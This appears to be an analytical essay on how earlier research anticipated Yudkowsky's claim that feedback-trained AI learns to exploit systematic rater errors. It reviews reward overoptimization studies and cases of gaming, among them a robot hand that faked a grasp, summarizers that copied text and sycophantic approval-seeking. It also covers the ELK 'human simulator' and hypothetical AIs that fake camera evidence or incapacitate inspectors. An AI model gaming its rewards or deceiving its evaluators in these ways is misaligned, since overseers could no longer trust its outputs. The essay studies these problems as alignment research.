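The small number of catalogue entries with human raters doesn't mean that people are hard to fool, because very few experiments in the field used human ratings. If those experiments made up 1% of the total but about 10% of the entries, systems trained on ratings would be unusually prone to gaming. Nobody counted the experiments, so the catalogue can't show whether people are easy or hard to fool.

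Deciding what belongs on such a list also takes judgment. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players and proved pivotal in the game. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad.

Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened. Somebody who finds the flipped Lego block obvious may also overestimate how predictable flattering chatbots were. Still, the catalogues were public and popular among people who worked on AI safety. Anyone who had read them by June 2022 should have expected systems to exploit flaws in new kinds of reward, including human ratings, at least sometimes.

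### Do more capable agents game more?

In January 2022, five months before MIRI's list, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which recorded cases where agents did not game their reward as well as cases where they did. Researchers need both to learn when gaming happens. The paper used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each task had a "true" reward and one or more proxy rewards that differed from it, with nine proxies in all. The researchers trained agents on the proxies and measured their performance on the true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the number of parameters in the agent, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

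Larger agents got a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

One of the sudden drops happened in a highway simulation, where the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small models let their cars merge from a side road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the side road. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than waiting to join it, but it made the average commute much longer, because the waiting cars did not move.

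The proxies were reasonable, and in most cases they correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even in agents that had learned to game them. This matters for reward models because a developer who finds that a reward model agrees with raters on ordinary answers might conclude that it is safe to optimize.

The other four proxies did no such damage. In Riverraid, for instance, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score rose too. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while time went on.)

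Some of the five failures depend on what counts as the true goal. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger agents lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin saves money only if it prevents a visit for about every 4,200 units. A patient who can afford the extra insulin might well prefer the larger agent. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues rate them lower because such a policy would be unpopular.

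Pan and colleagues also designed the nine proxies themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. None of the proxies was a human rater. But before MIRI's list came out, the experiment gave readers a reason to expect more capable agents to game their rewards more, sometimes without warning. Item 13 on MIRI's list, about problems that don't appear in weak systems, makes a similar point about superintelligence. Pan and colleagues also had trouble detecting bad agents by comparing them with a trusted one. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50%.

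### Summaries that raters disliked

An experiment at OpenAI had already produced gaming in a language model trained on human ratings. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to teach models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summaries written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

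Stiennon and colleagues then optimized a series of models to different degrees against the same reward model, and had raters compare the models' summaries with the human ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the raters' preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. This is called overoptimization, where the measured score keeps rising while the true objective gets worse.

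The reward model failed in this experiment because it had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries and gave useless scores to unfamiliar ones. The raters recognized that the summaries had become bad and said so, which is why the result shouldn't count as an early confirmation of item 20. If optimization had exploited a weakness in the raters themselves, their preference for the summaries would have kept rising along with the score, and the graph would have looked like a success.

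Another test in the same paper points to a possible error of each kind. Raters made small edits to improve some summaries, and a separate group compared the versions. The group preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, these figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. People may have had a mild bias towards longer summaries, although the shortening edits may have been smaller improvements. The reward model's bias was clearly stronger.

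An earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues built on gave better evidence of rater error. Its raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and they often disagreed with the researchers. They considered the trained model's summaries high quality, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. So years before Yudkowsky wrote item 20, a model had learned to satisfy raters who judged by the wrong standard.

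Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the problem by giving raters detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and sending them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). An optimist can fairly cite this as a systematic error that developers noticed and corrected, though a pessimist can reply that the correction depended on researchers being able to recognize a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues say the harder problem still to come is tasks where people can't easily judge the output.

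### A formula for overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) contains the standard measurements of overoptimization. It was published in October 2022, four months after MIRI's list, so its results can't count as already known when Yudkowsky wrote the list.

Collecting enough human ratings to measure the effect precisely was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*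 (2023), a later paper on the same problem, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers. To compare amounts of optimization, they used the KL divergence between the new and the original distribution of answers:

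KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

If nothing has changed, KL is zero. In the invented example about item 20, where a model's share of flattering answers goes from 10% to 86%, KL is about 1.6 nats. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of KL, which is about 1.3 in that example. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

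Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original model scores zero. A larger α means the gold score rises faster as optimization begins, and a larger β means the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score for best-of-n is d − 0.1d², which peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. At d = 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. The proxy score can keep rising throughout.

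| Distance d | KL in nats | Gold score | Answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

With these values, nobody could draw enough answers to reach the peak. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 answers, which gives a d of about 3.2. The gold score would turn down within that range only if β were larger relative to α.

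Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the second formula gives a peak gain of about 1.8 at d = 4.5, and the gain falls to zero at about d = 12. For any positive α and β, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula still held. That was a risky quantitative prediction, and item 20 contains none of that kind. Their formula for reinforcement learning has a known defect, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

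Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The larger language model did not game the proxy more than the smaller one. The two models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found for their agents, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might break the pattern.

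Suppose a proxy's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. Only half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, but true quality still rises, so this kind of noise alone can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

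### Reward-model error and rater error

When a reward model gives an answer too high a score, the mistake can have two sources:

total error = (reward − raters' judgment) + (raters' judgment − what raters would want on reflection)

Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model departs from the raters' judgments, with the gold model standing in for the raters. Item 20 concerns the gap between those judgments and what people really intend. Gao and colleagues say their experiment's main limitation is that it leaves out such mismatches, as when raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

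One of their examples shows both errors at once. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The experiment correctly records this as a proxy error.

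Out of 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the correct answer, a sponge, so the experiment counted it as an improvement. Most people would say the gold model was mistaken, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so a graph of gold scores can't show its mistakes.

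The two errors also need different remedies. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of pausing several times to collect new ratings and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score under reinforcement learning. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the score from about 1.8 to about 4.3. New ratings help because raters can then reject the strange answers that the old reward model scored highly.

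Yudkowsky argues that a better reward model doesn't correct a mistake the raters keep making, because it only learns the mistake more faithfully. A more accurate reward model also lets developers optimize harder before anything visibly goes wrong, which gives the raters' errors more influence over the result. Gao and colleagues didn't test this part of his argument, but their findings fit it.

### Scaling work since 2022

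*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the measurements to methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization. There was no proxy score to compare with a gold score, so the researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Overoptimization therefore occurred even without a reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it and may have made it worse.

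In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added the amount of training data to the formula. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far developers let the model move, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Ignoring constants, 22,000 comparisons are enough for a budget of 10 nats. Using 11 nats takes about 60,000, or 2.7 times as much data, and would improve performance by only about 5%. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it still held when the researchers added noise. But noise in the labels is different from a consistent bias, and these experiments can't reveal the gold model's own mistakes, even with a model that large.

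A theoretical paper from January 2026, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), comes closer to item 20 by letting the preference data themselves reward the wrong thing. It splits the reward into two parts:

reward = a × (true acceptability) + (1 − a) × (spurious feature)

The spurious feature earns reward in the preference data without making an answer more acceptable in use. It could be a confident tone, for example. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches what people need.

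Suppose a model gives a plain answer or a confident one, each half the time. The plain answer is acceptable to 90% of users and the confident one to 50%, so 70% of answers are acceptable. Let a be 0.6, and let the spurious feature be 1 for the confident answer and 0 for the plain one. The plain answer then gets a reward of 0.54 and the confident one 0.70. With a drift penalty of 0.1, training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to about 83% and lowers the share of acceptable answers from 70% to about 57%.

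*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a similar two-answer case where RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training. The paper proves that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often real raters reward such features strongly enough to cause it.

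## Who had already warned that feedback training would exploit raters?

Researchers had made the first three of item 20's four claims about human raters well before June 2022, and by 2019 OpenAI had seen all three hold in its own experiments. Yudkowsky deserves part of the credit because he set out the second claim on a website in 2016. The fourth claim had fewer precedents, and one of the earliest was also his.

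The four claims are that raters err systematically, that a model trained on their judgments learns the errors, that optimization favours outputs that trigger the errors, and that perfectly maximizing the learned target is lethal. A precedent must involve people judging what an AI system does, so most entries in the specification-gaming catalogues don't qualify.

### Warnings up to 2016

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices, and making human happiness, as the machines recognized it, their goal. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that a superintelligence with that goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. His warning is an early version of claim 4, with smiles in place of ratings. It doesn't include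 claim 1, because the people who smiled needn't have made any mistake. The problem is that the learned test for happiness also accepts things nobody would call happy.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed human evaluators directly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where their running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would be how happy the user would feel after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers have to use signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the room. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug does well on the quick signal but badly on the long inspection. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight and say that relying on quick signals makes reward hacking worse.

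This is claim 3, applied to a hasty human judgment. It contains only part of claim 1, because Amodei and colleagues treat a careful human judgment as correct. In their description, the designer knows the right objective, or can find it out by asking a person, but asking often is impractical. Their remedy is to give the robot a careful evaluation occasionally and let it learn which easily obtained signals predict the result of that evaluation.

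Suppose hiding a mess saves the robot 1 point's worth of effort. A careful inspector checks one office in 20 and deducts 50 points for a hidden mess. The average penalty for hiding is then 2.5 points, so the robot does better by cleaning. But if every inspector makes the kind of mistake item 20 concerns, such as forgetting to look behind the radiator, the robot can hide the mess there without penalty, however many inspections take place.

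Amodei and colleagues also considered combining several rewards, so that an agent would have to exploit all of them. They conceded that some bad behaviour might exploit them all at once, as happens when raters share a bias.

Amodei and colleagues came closest to claim 4 when they discussed where rewards come from. They wrote that if a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This is closer to item 18 than to claim 4, because the agent overrides its rater instead of exploiting an honest mistake. They didn't argue that everyone would die, and they thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative.

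### Yudkowsky's strawberry

In 2016, MIRI published its own research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. One of its eight topics, informed oversight, concerns cases where human overseers can't accurately assess what a system has done. Another is how to give a system goals about the world itself instead of about what its sensors show. Both topics are close to items 18 and 19 on the 2022 list, and informed oversight also overlaps with item 20.

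*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, is closer still. Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AGI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person, User1, places various objects in front of the webcam, and another, User2, presses a button to label the ones that count. The designers want the system to learn what a strawberry is, but the only labels it receives are User2's button presses. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2".

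Suppose User1 puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, and User2 presses the button. A system that has learned "there is a strawberry on the pedestal" wrongly predicts no press. A system that has learned the wrong concept, "User2 sees something that looks like a strawberry", fits the data better because it accounts for User2's mistake and correctly predicts the press.

This is claim 2. The argument is almost the same as the one at the end of item 20 on MIRI's list, with ratings in place of button presses. Yudkowsky last edited the page on 9 September 2016, nearly six years before the list appeared.

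### The robot hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that AI systems could learn fairly complex behaviour from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for simulated robots and Atari games.

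They knew that raters make mistakes, but they modelled the mistakes as random. They assumed that a rater has a 10% chance of choosing between the two clips by tossing a coin:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (probability from the Bradley–Terry model) + 0.05

The predicted probability then stays between 5% and 95% however large the difference in reward. This stops a few careless answers from distorting the reward model, but it makes a systematic error slightly worse. In the invented example, raters prefer a flattering wrong answer 60% of the time. The correction raises the reward model's estimate of their underlying preference for flattery to (0.60 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 61%, and optimization then raises flattery to about 91% instead of 86%.

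OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the research, described a robot trained to grasp an object. Raters judged its attempts on video, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The hand example illustrates claims 1 to 3 together. Raters predictably misjudged depth in a flat image, the reward model evidently learned to score the misleading view highly, and optimization led to behaviour that produced that view. OpenAI also warned more generally that in some domains its method can produce agents that trick their evaluators.

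The Pong agents that kept the ball in play forever, by contrast, exploited a reward model that Christiano and colleagues had trained only on early comparisons. New ratings help with that kind of failure, but they wouldn't have corrected the robot hand, because the raters would have kept approving the same videos. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. As in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, the correction depended on developers who could tell good work from bad, which in this case meant telling a real grasp from a fake one.

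Raters' predictable departures from the official objective can also help an agent learn. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. The game doesn't reward progress toward overtaking, but raters tended to reward any such progress. The agent trained on their ratings outperformed one trained on the game score with a comparable algorithm.

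### Copied summaries

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan for training AI systems on rewards learned from people. They listed reward hacking among the main obstacles and accepted that people can't directly evaluate some work. To address this, they proposed training AI assistants on easier tasks and having them help with the evaluation. A user who wanted a fantasy novel, for example, could have assistants check the plot for consistency. Leike and colleagues saw the weakness of human evaluation as a problem for researchers to solve, not as a reason to expect the approach to fail.

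In 2019, the OpenAI project that Stiennon and colleagues later built on produced the clearest early case of a language model exploiting its raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors saw four summaries at a time and chose the best. After 60,000 such choices, the model mostly copied sentences from the original text.

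| Result for the trained model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Raters preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred it to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

Raters almost always preferred the copied sentences to a human-written summary. They liked the first three sentences of the text even more, although anyone can produce those without a language model.

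Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They had told the raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. A model trained only to imitate human summaries paraphrased more, and was accurate in 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries. If this explanation is right, the raters were sensibly following their instructions.

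But that doesn't explain why the raters also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected some raters were mainly checking whether the sentences appeared in the original, because this is quick. If so, the model met the raters' standard, which differed from the one the researchers wanted it to learn.

When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the contractors 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Careless raters and raters who share a shortcut could both produce these rates, so the amount of disagreement alone couldn't have revealed a shared shortcut. The copying is better evidence of one, because random mistakes wouldn't have pushed the model so far in one direction.

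Ziegler and colleagues also warned against using the same group of raters to train and test a model. If the same raters do both, a high score shows that the model fits their ratings, but not that the ratings measure what matters. They wrote that their models are "incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process". That remark contains claims 1 to 3, and it is about a language model trained on human ratings, like the chatbots of the following years.

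In the follow-up project, OpenAI supervised raters more closely and changed how it paid them. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a summary of that project, OpenAI hired a few contractors at a flat hourly rate, which gave them less reason to rush.

### Models that seek approval

In March 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind extended these concerns to AI systems that act mainly by producing text. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, they warned that badly specified training could lead to deception and manipulation. The paper covered flawed training data and objectives in general, so rater error was only part of its subject.

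Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about approval more directly that September in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates are "saints", who want to help the child; "sycophants", who want to please the child in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions; and "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes. All of them can behave well in an interview, and the child knows too little about business to tell them apart.

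Suppose a saint reports that profits will fall for two years, while a sycophant gives a cheerful forecast. If the child rewards whoever brings better news, the sycophant gets the job. Cotra thought developers might likewise end up with a model that seeks their approval, because they reward whatever looks good to them. She presented this as a serious possibility, not as inevitable. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites Cotra among its sources for the claim that flawed training signals often lead to catastrophic behaviour, such as deceiving people.

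Cotra's sycophant has approval as its goal, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users may only have learned to give agreeable answers because they scored higher. Claim 4 concerns perfect maximization of ratings, so the system it describes is more like Cotra's sycophant. Cotra took the prospect of such a system more seriously than Yudkowsky did, given his doubts in item 16.

By November 2021, raters' biases had become a standard caveat in technical work. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, used the Bradley–Terry model without giving it any information about raters' systematic biases. The paper noted that this could lead the model to infer preferences badly, and cited earlier work that made the same point.

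### The human simulator

The most detailed precedent appeared in December 2021, six months before MIRI's list. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make an AI system report what it has worked out about the world, even when people can't check. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault:

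1. A network called the predictor takes in what the vault's camera shows and a planned series of actions. It predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge whether such predicted videos look good. A second model learns their judgments, and the system searches for plans that lead to good-looking videos.
3. Some plans produce a good video while losing the diamond. For example, the system might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering in some way, because otherwise it couldn't predict the video.
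4. The developers therefore add a third model, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
5. They train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened.

The developers hope to get a reporter that translates the predictor's calculations into plain answers. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

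In the easy cases, people believe the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and the training data can't distinguish them. In a hard case, where the plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator's answer is that it is still there, because a person would think so. The developers then learn nothing from the human simulator's answer.

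This can happen even if every label in the training data is correct. If people sometimes mislabel a video, the human simulator has an advantage because it "correctly copies the mistake" and the direct translator doesn't.

### Why regular errors matter

Christiano and colleagues think training could tolerate a few errors, and an invented calculation shows how the number and kind of errors might matter. Suppose training favours the reporter with the shortest total description in bits, counting both the reporter itself and a list of all the labels it gets wrong. Real training doesn't calculate this total, but penalties for complexity can push it in a similar direction.

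Suppose the direct translator takes 10,000 bits and the human simulator takes 10,500. Suppose also that people have labelled 10,000 videos and made 100 mistakes. Stating which 100 labels are wrong takes about 800 bits. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a short rule such as "people are fooled by glass diamonds in dim light" can replace the list. Assume each rule takes 50 bits.

| The 100 mistakes | Direct translator with a list | Direct translator with rules | Human simulator |
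|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,800 | not possible | 11,300 |
| All of one kind | 10,800 | 10,050 | 10,500 |
| Of 20 kinds | 10,800 | 11,000 | 10,500 |

If the mistakes are random, the human simulator can't predict them either and needs the same list of them, so training favors the direct translator. If all the mistakes are of one kind, the best reporter is a direct translator that copies the mistake about glass diamonds but is truthful about everything else. Training favors the human simulator only when the mistakes are regular and of many kinds, because a single model of human psychology is then shorter than a separate rule for each kind.

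This is a second reason it matters that raters' errors are regular. It also shows that item 20 assumes a system will learn a general theory of how people go wrong, though a system can learn the errors in its training data without one. In the one-exception case, claim 2 is true of the errors people made during training, but the reporter won't copy other errors people would make in new situations. Yudkowsky needs the general theory to conclude that the best explanation of human answers is "a psychological concept that correctly predicts the higher scores" people would give to error-producing cases.

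### How close is the human simulator to item 20?

The central idea is the same. A model that predicts people's answers will fit the training data at least as well as one that represents the truth, and better if people make mistakes. In both cases, a system that then searches for good answers will tend to find situations where people are wrong.

But the human simulator can arise without any mistakes in the training data, so in that respect Christiano and colleagues describe a broader problem than item 20 does. Perfect raters who label only the cases they understand could still end up with a reporter that misleads them about the rest.

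Christiano and colleagues were also less certain than Yudkowsky, who says flatly that the best explanation of human answers includes the errors. They propose a training method, look for any plausible situation in which it would fail, and then try to repair it. Their argument therefore shows only that training could produce a human simulator.

They were more hopeful about fixing the labels, too. Their suggestions included penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. Because they saw several promising ways to deal with bad labels, they left the subject mostly to an appendix. They hoped to make significant progress on the whole problem by the end of 2022.

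From his strawberry page, they thought Yudkowsky seemed tentatively optimistic about handling flawed labels in the machine learning of the time, and expected the trouble to come with sufficiently powerful AI. If that is right, the 2016 version of his argument was not a forecast about systems as weak as the first chatbots, which matters for how much credit he should get for predicting how later chatbots behaved. Item 20 neither repeats nor withdraws this reservation.

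Christiano and colleagues also came close to claim 4. They mentioned futures in which cameras show happy people although everyone is dead, and they worried that an AI might incapacitate the people sent to check on the vault and write their reports for them. In both cases the AI seizes or fakes the evidence, as in item 18, and neither case depends on an honest rater making a mistake.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, says that readers who find the problem important should give "significant epistemic credit" to MIRI's researchers, who had been interested in it long before ARC's researchers were. The problem here is the broader one of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's, which the report describes as closely related to its own.

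### Warnings in the first assistant papers

The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 reports a small example of rater bias in a model that OpenAI had already released to customers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, answering a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several possibilities. They suspected that this happened because they had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. Raters may therefore have tended to favour hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation contains claims 1 to 3, although the researchers didn't test it and the harm was slight.

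They also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes accepted the false premise of a question, such as why it is important to eat socks after meditating. This looks like sycophancy, but they blamed a shortage of such questions in the training data rather than the raters' preferences. If they were right, the failure isn't an example of item 20, and a chatbot's agreement with a mistaken user isn't enough to show that raters rewarded agreement.

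In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company Amodei had co-founded, published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found their researchers agreed with the contractors' choices only about 63% of the time. They mostly set honesty aside because they thought other methods might train it better than human feedback alone. This suggests they had doubts about how well raters could judge truth, but they didn't argue that the model would learn to exploit the raters' mistakes.

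### What was new in June 2022?

The table marks a claim as "partly" present if an author implied it, or made it about something close to human ratings.

| Date | Text | Raters err systematically | Model learns the errors | Optimization favours the errors | Perfect maximization is lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky on smiling faces | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
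| 2016 | Yudkowsky on strawberries | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | No, random errors only | No | No | No |
| 2017 | OpenAI on the robot hand | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2021 | Kenton and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2021 | Cotra | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
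| 2021 | *B-Pref* | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 2021 | Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
| June 2022 | MIRI, item 20 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Some of these marks are debatable, but moderate changes wouldn't alter the result that none of claims 1 to 3 was new. Claim 3 matters most for later chatbots, and several earlier authors stated it more explicitly than Yudkowsky did, because readers of item 20 have to infer that optimization will push a model toward the errors. Ziegler and colleagues had made the point about a language model three years earlier, with an example.

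Claim 4 has the best case for novelty. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned harm to the person who gives the reward, and Yudkowsky had described a similar disaster with smiles. But no earlier text in the table states outright that perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the raters because of their systematic errors, as Yudkowsky does in a single sentence in 2022. Still, the claim is a short step from what he and others had already written.

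Item 20 also combines the pieces of the argument very briefly and states them with unusual confidence. That may have made the argument easier to remember and discuss, but it doesn't make the prediction new. However, Yudkowsky's boast in item 41 is about the whole list, so earlier versions of a single entry don't refute it.

Yudkowsky has a strong case for having made claim 2 first, based on his 2016 page, and a reasonable one for claim 4. OpenAI's researchers have the better case for claim 3 as it applies to human raters, since they published an example in 2017. Even earlier statements may exist, which would weaken both cases. The 2022 list was not the first to make any of these three claims. Someone who had read only the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and ARC could have predicted by the end of 2021 that chatbots would learn to exploit their raters.

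## Did other researchers in 2022 already expect this?

Researchers had published item 20's main ideas before June 2022, but a few papers can't show how many other researchers believed them. Judging by their responses to MIRI's list, most alignment researchers accepted that raters make systematic errors and that a model could learn those errors. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether developers could keep the errors under control. It is harder to tell what machine-learning researchers in general expected.

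### Eight ratings at DeepMind

In the summer of 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on the list, on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". They published the results without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) and stressed that they spoke only for themselves.

The eight named nine items they agreed with most, four they disagreed with most, and 16 that divided them most. Item 18, about deceiving or replacing the operators, was one of the nine. Item 20 and 13 others were in none of these groups, which could mean several things. Everyone who commented on item 3, one of those 13, mostly agreed with it, while the only comment on item 10, another of them, was a disagreement.

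The team noticed that people often agreed with a statement but thought it mattered less for the risk from AGI than Yudkowsky did, and that many of them then chose a middle rating. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications.

This flaw probably affected item 20. Some members rated the original text, but others rated a summary that included only the first of its four claims, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Few people would dispute that claim. Suppose a member is 98% sure that raters err systematically, 90% sure that a model would then learn the errors, and 80% sure that optimization would then favour them. She is 98% sure of the summary but only 71% sure of the first three claims together. She could sensibly choose "agree" for the summary and "mostly agree" for the original text.

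All eight had also read Yudkowsky's list before rating it, so he may have persuaded some of them to agree. And eight people are a small sample. Even if eight randomly chosen researchers had all agreed with a claim, about 30% of the field could still have disagreed. These eight all worked for one company and weren't chosen at random. The person who ran the survey later wrote that other groups had apparently not repeated it.

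### Could developers correct the errors?

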